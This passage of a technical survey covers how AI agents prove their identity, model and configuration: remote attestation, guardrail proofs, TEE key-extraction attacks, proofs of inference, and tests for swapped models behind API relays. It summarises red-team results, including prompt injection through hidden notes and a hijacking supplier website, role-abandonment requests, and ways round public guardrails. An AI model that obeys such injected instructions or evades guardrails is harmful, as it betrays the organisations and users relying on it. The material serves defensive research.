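Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, argue for using existing tools to identify agents. Their draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, applies WIMSE and OAuth to agents and defines no new protocol. A2A takes a similar approach and treats agents as ordinary business applications.

Many of the failures published so far support this view. The pipeline that Bappy and colleagues attacked required no credentials. Moltbook had not set basic access rules on its database, so a new kind of identity would not have helped it.

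Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity for agents has to start from first principles. Anyone can copy a model and run many instances of it, agents may keep no memory between sessions, and the same input can produce different outputs. A credential that establishes what an agent is therefore cannot guarantee what it will do. Some organisations are already building new frameworks. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents one intended to work across agent protocols.

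Unpredictability is a weaker argument than Otsuka and colleagues suggest, because no credential, including a new one, can guarantee what its holder will do. Their comparison is also mainly with systems designed for people, such as passwords and fingerprints, whereas workload identities were designed for software that companies constantly copy and restart. Of the existing standards they evaluate, they rate only SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for use.

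They have a stronger case on delegation. OAuth handles a single handover well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several. Suppose the manufacturer's orchestrator delegates a task to the credit company's agent, which passes the reading of foreign accounts to a translation agent at a third company. The company that holds those accounts may want proof that each step was legitimate and that no agent gained extra authority. Trujillo also knows of no standard that fully covers this, but the draft fills the gap with ordinary certificates and a rule borrowed from OAuth that each token can carry no more authority than the one before it. The missing part may therefore be an agreed set of rules for using existing tools. Every company in a chain would have to adopt those rules before the last one could check the first.

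## Can an agent prove which model, instructions and code it is running?

Even if every company in a chain agreed on rules for credentials, the credit company could replace its agent's model and keep using the same key. Remote attestation is meant to expose such a change by letting a client check what software a distant machine has loaded without relying on the owner's account.

The method needs a part of the machine that the owner can't secretly alter. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or change. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that this protection holds even against a cloud company's own operating system, and that newer designs can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others).

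When software loads into the protected area, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), this is typically a chain of hashes, so one short value covers everything loaded. The chip then signs the measurement with an attestation key, which the chip maker has certified as belonging to a genuine processor.

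### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer will use the credit company's agent only if it runs an approved model, approved instructions and approved code. Real measurements are long, but a toy version shows how the chain works. Start at 0. For each file, double the running value, add the file's hash and take the remainder after dividing by 33. If the three files have the hashes 8, 11 and 5, the running value goes from 8 to 27 (2 × 8 + 11) and then to 26 (2 × 27 + 5 = 59, less 33). The manufacturer therefore has 26 on its list of approved measurements. The exchange goes as follows:

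1. The manufacturer's software picks a random number, 7419, and sends it to the credit company's machine.
2. The program in the protected area creates a new key pair for this conversation and asks the chip for a report.
3. The chip puts the measurement, the random number and a hash of the new public key into the report, and signs it.
4. The manufacturer's software checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the measurement is on its list, and that the random number is 7419.
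5. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the supplier check so that only the holder of the new private key can read it.

If the credit company has switched to a cheaper model whose file has the hash 9, the running values become 9, 29 and 30. The chip still signs the report, but 30 isn't on the list, so the manufacturer's software doesn't send the task. The credit company can't change the 30 to 26 either, because the signature would no longer match the report.

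The credit company might instead send a report it saved yesterday, when the approved model was still running. That report has a valid signature and the right measurement, but it fails too because it contains yesterday's random number.

Someone could also keep one approved machine to answer challenges and do the real work on another. The new key pair prevents this, because only the program inside the approved machine can decrypt the task. The manufacturer still has to check the approved program's code to know that it doesn't pass tasks on to other machines.

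Like a signature check, this one almost never fails by chance, but even a harmless update changes the measurement. Someone has to review each new version and add its measurement to the list before the agent can resume work, so a company that updates its agent every day would need daily reviews.

### Omega

An agent is harder to measure than an ordinary program because its parts come from several companies. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that attestation of a virtual machine normally covers all its software as a single package, without identifying whose model or tools are inside. Their system, Omega, measures the parts separately.

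Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, connected to a separately protected graphics processor that produces its own attestation report. Omega measures the platform software, the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and a policy that lists what the agent may do. In the paper's sample program, the agent's standing instructions are part of its code, so the measurement covers them too. For each request, Omega also hashes the user's input, the user's own policy and the result.

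Model files are large, so hashing everything for every request would be slow. Omega instead uses a method Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. It hashes rarely changed parts once, keeps those hashes in protected memory, and hashes only the new material for each request. The signed report combines the stored hashes with the new ones.

| What Omega attests | When it must do the work | Reported time |
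|---|---|---|
| Platform | At the client's first contact | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | When an application first runs | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | When an application first runs | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | At every request | About 0.2 seconds |

Attestation could therefore take about 26 seconds for the first request and about a fifth of a second for each later one. If the credit company used Omega, every supplier report would come with evidence of the model, code and policy that produced it. If the model changed between two reports, the company could detect the change from the second report's evidence, but would miss it if it checked only once at the start of a long task.

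The protected hardware also slows the agent down. In web-browsing tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the agent's turns took on average 7% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. These figures exclude the time spent on measurements.

Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols. They assumed an attacker who could read, change or block any message on the network. Tamarin proved that if a user accepts Omega's report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound.

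The proof is also about Omega's design, which the prototype doesn't fully implement. The prototype doesn't yet have the internal barriers meant to separate agents from the software that supervises them, and the team tested it without the measured startup that the chain of hashes depends on. The timings are useful estimates, but nobody has yet shown that a complete Omega resists attack.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

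A company may prefer to prove one fact about its agent and keep the rest secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that an agent is running a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break its rules. The guardrail's code is public, while the agent's instructions stay private.

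The developer places the guardrail in a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper first, and the wrapper then loads the agent. For each reply, the hardware signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a second value,

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the reply. Users can compute the expected measurement from the public code, and *d* from the messages in front of them. If both match and the signature is valid, the declared guardrail was running when the agent produced the reply, and nobody has altered the reply since.

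Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as the model and Amazon's TEE. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the reply in 100, and the check caught the change every time. This shows the software works as intended, but the result is expected because hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes.

Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. The paper gives 34% as the average, but its four measurements average 30%. Producing a report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. Amazon's design keeps the whole wrapper in memory, so it needs a larger machine, which costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $130 more a month.

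Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. The guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. A fact-checking guardrail called Loki caught 81% of the false statements. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for ways around it. In the paper's example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof while giving its users misleading advice.

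If the agent can run commands in the protected area, it may also be able to interfere with the wrapper and bypass the guardrail. The measurement would not change, because the hardware took it before the agent loaded. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not their own programs.

The order of loading matters even more for detecting substitution. Proof-of-Guardrail attests the inspector, but its measurement doesn't cover the agent, so a developer could replace the agent's instructions between two replies and both reports would look the same. Because GPT-5.1 ran on outside servers, the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but it can't verify which model the service used to answer.

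### Instructions that arrive later

Attestation can't detect that the doctored supplier website has hijacked an agent, because the agent is still running the approved software. Checking the software more often doesn't help. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions just before each run, but a hijacked agent would still pass. The paper tests this comparison only in a simulation.

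Omega limits what a hijacked agent can do. Software outside the agent checks each tool call and each message to another agent against a policy, and blocks those that the policy doesn't allow. Bodea and colleagues tried five kinds of prompt injection on an agent running on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never with them, although for one kind this depended on the user refusing a request for confirmation. The researchers wrote each policy knowing which attack it had to stop, so an unforeseen attack might succeed.

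The agent also did its ordinary work less reliably under attack, making the correct tool call for 99% of requests without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policies on. A false credit report would break none of these policies, because the agent's job is to write reports. An investigator could at least use Omega's signed log of the agent's actions to see which outside sources it had consulted. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job, which turns attestation into a form of behaviour monitoring.

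### What a measurement stands for

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is any good. The manufacturer can compute the measurement of public code for itself and ask an expert to read the code. If the credit company keeps its code secret, an outsider can't tell from the number 26 what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that such a company can prove that something ran correctly, but attestation alone can't show that the program is trustworthy.

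The survey describes a way round this in which an auditor inspects the private code and ties the findings to its hash. A client then only has to check that the attested hash matches the audited one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the audit itself inside a TEE, so the auditor can keep its test questions from the model's owner, who can keep the weights from the auditor. Its prototype tested Llama 3.1 on standard benchmarks. After an audit, a client can verify that it is using the audited model. However, an audit covers only one version, and a benchmark can miss a hidden fault.

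Without an audit, the manufacturer could still notice if the measurement changed and ask why.

### Closed models

Attestation works only if whoever runs the model agrees to it. In Omega, the model's weights sit inside the protected machine, where the platform can hash them. Many agents instead send requests to a closed model on its developer's servers. The credit company cannot attest those servers, even if it is honest, and neither can a relay between the company and the servers.

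Some large companies already run systems that could support this kind of proof, mainly to protect privacy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta use protected hardware to answer AI requests without being able to read them. Its author thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building something similar. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in a paper on confidential computing for AI, list attestation of the running software among the guarantees a service provider should offer. A provider could use the same systems to let clients confirm which model answered, if it chose to publish the measurements.

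Clients would also need a common format for the evidence. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties the model's identity to hashes of the input and output, along with details from the attestation. A manufacturer could keep such a receipt with each supplier report. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, and it leaves recipients to decide whether to trust the evidence.

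### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the keys inside the chip staying secret, and in 2025 several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false reports for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer, and extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

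This matters for the supplier check because if the credit company owned its server and was willing to attack it, the company could run any model and still send reports showing the approved measurement.

The chip makers consider such attacks outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel maintains this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD rules out any mitigation for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD issued updates against another physical attack, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that one out of scope too.

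Chuang and colleagues reply that the exclusion doesn't fit how people use TEEs. Server TEEs rely on a data centre's operator to guard the machines, but many customers adopt TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) likewise describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. A fix for existing processors looks unlikely, because Intel has indicated that no update can replace their memory encryption.

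The practical response is to check who holds the machine. Intel (2025) advises clients to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says that owners can identify the machines they control. Sakurai's TEE Anchor makes this check possible for chips from several makers. The organisation that guards a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, and the client compares this identifier with the one in the attestation report. A key stolen from another machine would not help an attacker, because the chip maker has tied it to that machine's identifier. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

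With such a certificate, the manufacturer could insist that the credit company's agent run in a large cloud provider's data centre, where the credit company's staff can't touch the server. The manufacturer would then be trusting the cloud provider's guards as well as the chip.

Flaws in the chip's software are easier to handle. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes one that an administrator could exploit without opening the machine. AMD released a fix, and its notice lists the version numbers that an attestation report from a patched machine should show. A client can refuse any report with a lower number.

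### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof of computation can show which model ran without relying on protected hardware. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. A provider that swaps the model can't produce a valid proof. A proof that reveals nothing about the weights is called zero-knowledge.

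The client can check the calculation without repeating it by testing the provider's claims at random points. Suppose the provider has committed to the line 4*x* + 3 as one part of the calculation and must state the sum of its values at 0 and 1. The true sum is 3 + 7 = 10. A provider that claims 11 must present a different line, such as 5*x* + 3, whose values do add up to 11. The client then picks a random point, say *x* = 20. The false line gives 103, but the committed line gives 83, so the client detects the lie. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so with billions of points to choose from, cheating almost never works.

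*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how real systems extend this idea. These systems represent the model as layers of additions and multiplications. Random tests then reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the one before it, until only the input and the committed weights remain to be checked.

Producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the model. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran a system called zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores, it took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That is about 1,560 times as long as the model itself took to run. Their method, which proves parts of the model in parallel, was up to 6.8 times faster.

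The time needed to generate proofs has fallen quickly for larger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists earlier results, and *Sable* (2026) reports a much faster one from November. The table converts these results to seconds per token, but the hardware and the strength of the proofs differ between them.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 124 million | 2.3 seconds |
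| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | 150 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | About 0.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | About 0.02 seconds |

*Sable* attributes part of its lead over zkLLM to a faster graphics processor. Its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, which may deter the owner of a closed model. But the paper also cites FlashProve, which hides the weights and takes about as long for each parameter a model uses.

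*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a comparison from the same month, found that published proof systems took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Only two of them reported how long the model took without a proof, and their slowdowns ranged from about 10 to 1,000 times. Published figures can also be hard to reproduce. When the researchers ran the public version of zkLLM on somewhat different hardware, they estimated a total time of 25.5 minutes, while its developers had reported 13.4.

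As recently as September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated proofs of inference as still needing research and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. The November results weaken its argument that the overhead is orders of magnitude too high, but the overhead is still substantial. At 0.02 seconds per token, proving a task in which the model processed 50,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes, while Omega adds a fifth of a second to each request. Storage adds to the overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is aimed at commercial services, needs 32 to 64 bytes of extra data per parameter, or one to two terabytes for a model of Sable's size.

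A provider can avoid most of this work by letting the client check only part of the calculation, which gives a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals only those along one path through the model. For Llama 2 7B, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The client has to download about 3.4 megabytes.

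For now, proofs make most sense for occasional checks on important decisions, and *NanoZK* explicitly excludes live conversation from its scope. Even if proofs took little compute, they would cover only the model's calculation, so a proof would still be valid if the supplier's website had hijacked the agent.

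## How many attacks do identity and attestation checks stop in a test?

A company that hires another company's agent would probably combine several checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, published by Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain in November 2026, tested such a combination in a simulated network of organisations. Turning on all the checks raised the average share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The checks on keys, certificates and configurations stopped almost every attack they were designed for, but had no effect on prompt injection.

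### Five layers of checks

Each of the eight simulated organisations resembled a university. It had agents for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, and a fifth that dealt with outsiders. ATI places a checking program outside the agents' models and gives it five layers:

- **Identity:** the agent must sign its request with a private key.
- **Trust:** a member organisation must have issued the agent's certificate, to one of its own agents, and the certificate must still be valid.
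- **Attestation:** the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its standing instructions must match approved versions.
- **Policy:** each database read or write must obey three rules, one of which forbids writing to another organisation's records.
- **Accountability:** the program adds each allowed action to a signed log, but blocks nothing.

Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attack scenarios. They ran each one in five wordings on five models, three times per combination, for a total of 75 trials per scenario, and repeated these trials as they added layers. The attacks involved only two of the eight organisations.

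Five judge models read each transcript and voted on whether the attack had failed. Four of the judges were also models under test, so some graded their own transcripts. However, the judges agreed on 96% of their votes, so a single judge rarely changed a verdict.

An attack also counted as stopped if the agent's own model refused to go along with it, so even without any checks, many attacks failed. For each attack, the table shows the share stopped just before and just after the researchers added the layer aimed at it.

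| Attack | Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from outside the federation | Trust | 56% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Trust | 54% | 100% |
| Certificate issued by the wrong member organisation | Trust | 75% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Trust | 37% | 93% |
| Swapped model | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
| Altered tool | Attestation | 81% | 100% |
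| Edited system prompt (standing instructions) | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Repeat of a transaction already processed | Policy | 15% | 75% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | Policy | 16% | 71% |

The benefit of attestation is clearest when an agent's model is swapped. The researchers secretly replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the agent's job. Its behaviour gave the other agents no reason to object, so every swap succeeded until the software compared the model with the approved one.

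The 93% figure for the compromised partner comes from five failures, and in four of those no judge returned a verdict. The policy rules had real gaps. For example, the rule against repeated transactions checks for a transaction number, which some models left out.

### What the totals include

The overall figures are plain averages across scenarios, so they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. Only 11 of the 14 scenarios ran in every configuration, and on those the average rose from 40% to 80%. For the other three (an expired certificate, a wrongly issued certificate and an edited system prompt), Nguyen and Husain measured only the undefended system and the layer that stops the attack, and inferred the other values from how the checks work. All three reached 100%, which lifts the final average to 84%. That average would rise if the test included more attacks of the kind the checks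 were built for, and fall if it included more kinds of prompt injection.

Both totals also include the policy layer, which checks what an agent does, not who or what it is. With only identity, trust and attestation turned on, the average was 76% across all 14 scenarios. The paper's figures for the 11 scenarios that ran throughout average 69%.

### The attacks that remained

Four scenarios showed no clear benefit from any layer:

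| Attack | No defence | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in notes the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| Agent told to abandon its role and extract another office's data | 44% | 67% |
| Staff member asks for a bulk export of records | 96% | 81% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The hidden instruction is the same kind of attack as the doctored supplier website. The average combines very different results across models. Two models never stopped this attack, and another stopped it 93% of the time.

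The request for data from two offices looks exactly like a legitimate task that needs data from both, so a rule against it would also block legitimate work. ATI flags such requests in its log for a person to review, including the legitimate ones, so reviewers would get a false alarm each time someone made a legitimate one.

Protection against bulk exports seems to have got worse, but none of the checks makes such an export easier. Nguyen and Husain treat unexplained swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise. The gains against the altered tool and the wrongly issued certificate are no larger than that, so the better evidence for those checks is that protection against both attacks reached 100%. Some of the noise may come from failed model calls, because three of the five models sometimes returned empty replies in the earliest configurations and the judges may have scored them. An empty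 reply gives an attacker nothing, so scoring these replies may have made the undefended system look slightly safer than it was.

The checks did not noticeably interfere with ordinary work. Agents completed 82 of 90 trials of the six benign tasks without ATI and 83 with it. All the checks on one request took about 174 microseconds, far less time than a model takes to answer. However, the benign tasks were everyday jobs within and between offices, so they don't show how often a legitimate update to a model or its instructions would lock an agent out.

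### How far the results apply

ATI's attestation is much weaker than the chip-signed reports in Bodea and colleagues' Omega. In the ATI test, the checking program ran in the same process as the agent and compared the model and tool with approved values. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that this setup cannot protect against someone who controls the machine. The tool check compares only module and function names, so new code under an old name might pass.

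The attestation check also ran only once, when a request entered the network. If the first agent passed the work to a second, nothing checked the second agent's model or instructions, so the check would miss a substitution further down the chain or later in the task. *Attestation is All You Need* describes a system that gathers new evidence every second, but that evidence covers an agent's actions, not its configuration.

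A bigger limitation for a client is that each organisation in the test checked its own agent before letting it answer. In the supplier check, the credit company would be inspecting its own agent. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which the organisation receiving a request checks the agent that sent it, but their results do not come from that package. It would let the credit company verify the manufacturer's orchestrator, but the manufacturer needs to verify the credit company's agent.

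Under the package's rules, each organisation decides which versions of its own agents are approved. This would expose a change that an employee or intruder made without permission, but a credit company that switched to a cheaper model could approve the new model and issue a new credential.

The test did not include a thief with a genuine key, either. The paper's "stolen certificate" scenario used a certificate that no member had issued. ATI cannot recognise a stolen key until someone revokes the certificate.

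All five agent models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old. Newer models would probably refuse a different share of the attacks, so the "before" figures are weak evidence about current systems. The results for the key, certificate and configuration checks should change less with newer models, because ordinary software makes those decisions.

The perfect scores are also less impressive because the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the checks. Like Jin and colleagues' tests with altered code and replies, the trials confirm that the software works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would stop an attacker who had studied it and looked for a way around it.

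### Perfect scores in other tests

Several other tests have produced perfect or nearly perfect scores in the same way. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) tested a protocol that adds a signed record to a token each time one agent delegates to another. (Fane's draft has the same initials but is a different protocol.) The protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six (67%), and unsigned requests stopped none. One of the two attacks that ordinary tokens missed was delegating a task without stating a purpose, which only the new protocol forbids. Prakash notes that the protocol does not stop someone who replays a token before it expires or who has stolen the private key.

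*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that its system blocked all 174 test cases with no false alarms, but the cases were versions of 11 attack patterns run on different software frameworks. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) more carefully describes its 18 scripted attacks as tests of whether the software has certain properties, not as a sample of what attackers do.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) is the closest comparison with ATI. Zhou's certificates name an agent's model and include a hash of its tools. For open-source tools, the hash covers the code, so the check can detect changes to a tool's code even if its name stays the same. Any mismatch cancels the agent's access.

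Zhou ran seven attacks on a pipeline of five agents that used Claude models. The detection system caught all seven, including one in which an agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 although its certificate named Claude Sonnet 4. OAuth detected none of them, because it verifies who an agent is but not what it runs. In another attack, the agent's certificate and declared model were both correct, but its output came from the attacker. The certificate check passed, and the system detected the attack only afterwards, by rerunning the declared model on the same input. The system does not block prompt injection, although its records can help an investigator find where the hostile text entered.

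There were no false alarms in 90 honest runs, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate as high as 3.3%, or about 330 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. An exact comparison should produce far fewer.

### When the attacker holds a valid key

The informative failures occur when the attacker has genuine credentials. *SAGA* (2025) describes a system in which a central provider registers agents and decides which of them may contact each other. In tests with eight kinds of hostile agent, the system refused seven and accepted the eighth, which held a valid token. That agent could continue until its token expired or reached its request limit.

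*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests checks on a medical reimbursement system in which a patient's agent passes a claim through a hospital's agent to an insurer's. The checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The remaining attack added a permission, and it succeeded because the software checked who was in the chain of agents but not whether their authority had grown.

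In a separate experiment, a dishonest hospital agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and sent the claim on, and the claim passed every check. All the agents shared one secret key for protecting the record of what the patient's side had authorised, so the hospital's agent could write a new record that looked genuine. A signature that only the patient's agent could produce would have exposed the change.

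*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested signed approvals and an independent list of permitted actions, both separately and together. In the pipeline, one agent reviewed each task and another carried it out. The attacker took over the reviewer, forged its approvals and held the secret used to sign them. Requiring a signed approval was no better than having no defence. The list of permitted actions blocked every unsafe task, with or without the signature. Safin and colleagues ran this comparison only once, on 60 tasks, but the signature result is what one would expect when the attacker holds the secret.

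Storing the key in special hardware doesn't solve this problem. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) points out that this hardware controls where a key is kept but not who may ask for a signature.

Checks in ordinary software are far more reliable than a model's judgement. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models invalid proofs of authority. Two models still requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials, but a software check blocked every request. The same check could let a false claim through if it came with a valid proof from a compromised signer.

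Attackers can also compromise the organisation that vouches for everyone else. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) attacked the central provider in SAGA. Once they controlled parts of it, they could register users without verifying them and let agents make forbidden contacts.

The strongest remedy that Laws and colleagues tested requires several machines to agree on each decision, so that a few compromised ones cannot change it. For the most common type of request, this cut the number of requests the system could handle to about 1% of the original. Monitoring the provider's logs preserved about 95%, and sending the provider test requests preserved about 85%, but these methods detect misconduct rather than prevent it.

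## Can a client tell from the answers that a different model is responding?

The software that detected the swapped model in Nguyen and Husain's test could look up the model's name, but a client without that access has to rely on the answers. If the credit company buys its agent's model through a relay, it can check whether it is getting the model it pays for by sending the relay test questions and comparing the answers with a reference from the model's developer.

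In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from each of three unofficial relays, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a program that sends set questions and compares the answers with a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. However, four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A relay would not save money that way, so some of these matches may be errors. The researchers treat a match as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof.

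The quality of the answers is a poor guide to which model wrote them. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves on advanced science questions, it scored 42.9%, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. It fell clearly behind only on competition mathematics. Scores can also drop when the model appears unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each relay, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The study does not establish what lowered the scores.

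### Honest hosts differ too

The same model can answer differently on two honest services. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the model's weights, settings and hardware fixed, changed only the software that ran it, and still got different outputs. Each program does the arithmetic slightly differently, which can shift the probability of a token, and one different token can change the rest of the answer.

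Hosts also choose settings such as the temperature (how random the model's choices are), penalties for repetition, and default instructions, and they seldom document them (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *API-TAIL*). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *AgentProv*) scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. At 44% of them, the number of tokens billed did not fit the model's official format, in some cases because the host had added hidden instructions. A test that reacts to any difference would flag many of these hosts as having swapped the model.

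### Comparing two sets of answers

Most current tests build on an idea that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied to language models. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so a single answer proves little. The client therefore collects many answers from the endpoint and many from the reference, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. It measures how far apart they are with

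*D* = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer)

If the same model wrote both the endpoint answers and the reference answers, an endpoint answer resembles a reference answer as much as it resembles another endpoint answer, and *D* is close to 0. Gao and colleagues score similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token or character.

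A permutation test then checks whether *D* is too large to be chance. The client pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates *D*. If few of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the sources probably differ.

Suppose the client asks each side to name a fruit four times, and the reference returns "apple" every time while the endpoint returns "pear" every time. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two sets of four, and only 2 of them, about 3%, separate the fruits this completely. That is below the usual limit of 5%, so the test flags the endpoint. But if each side had given the other's fruit once, 34 of the 70 splits would produce a distance at least as large, and the client would have learned almost nothing.

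Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected about 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. Their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against subtle changes, such as storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. It detected complete swaps almost every time, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Some of the 11 differed more from the published model than an entirely different model would have. The test can't distinguish a swapped model from heavy compression or faulty settings, so the flagged endpoints had not necessarily switched models.

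To allow for some honest differences in hosting, Gao and colleagues accepted an endpoint that matched the published weights at either of two common levels of precision. Later work suggests that this is not enough. Wang and colleagues ran five small open models and changed only the standing instructions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged three of the five models when the only change was an added blank space. Across three versions of the instructions, it flagged 10 of 15 honest cases. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a related method, which checks whether the endpoint's answers rank as expected among answers from a genuine copy. That method flagged 8 of the same 15 cases. *CertClaim* (2026) attributes such errors to comparing an endpoint with the claimed model in only one configuration.

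Making the test more tolerant can cause it to miss real substitutions. Mei and colleagues recalibrated both methods to accept a wide range of honest configurations. With 200 requests, neither could then detect an endpoint that diverted 10% of its traffic to another model.

Even with identical hosting, a credit company that tested an honest relay every day at a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year.

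### When the relay diverts only some requests

A relay can save money by sending only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts a share *r* at random, then

chance that *n* test requests include no diverted ones = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a substitute model answers 5% of requests, a test of 20 requests has about a 36% chance of never reaching it. With 100 requests, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

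A test can include diverted requests without the client recognising the substitute's answers. Suppose 5% of requests are diverted and only half of the substitute's answers look unusual for the advertised model. The chance that 100 requests contain no unusual answer from the substitute is then about 8%. If the genuine model also gives an unusual answer 1% of the time, 63% of tests with no diversion will contain at least one, so the client can't raise an alarm over a single odd answer. To keep false alarms below 5%, it would have to wait for four unusual answers. The test would then detect the diversion only about 45% of the time, even though it almost certainly included several diverted requests.

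Partial substitution is therefore much harder to detect than a complete swap. It also matters more for an agent that does the same job thousands of times, because a relay that diverts one request in 20 would still give the credit company hundreds of supplier reports from the wrong model.

### Obscure facts, random numbers and unlikely answers

Three tests from 2026 look for signals that are less sensitive to hosting. The table gives their developers' own results.

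| Test | What the client observes | What it needs for comparison | Size of one test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
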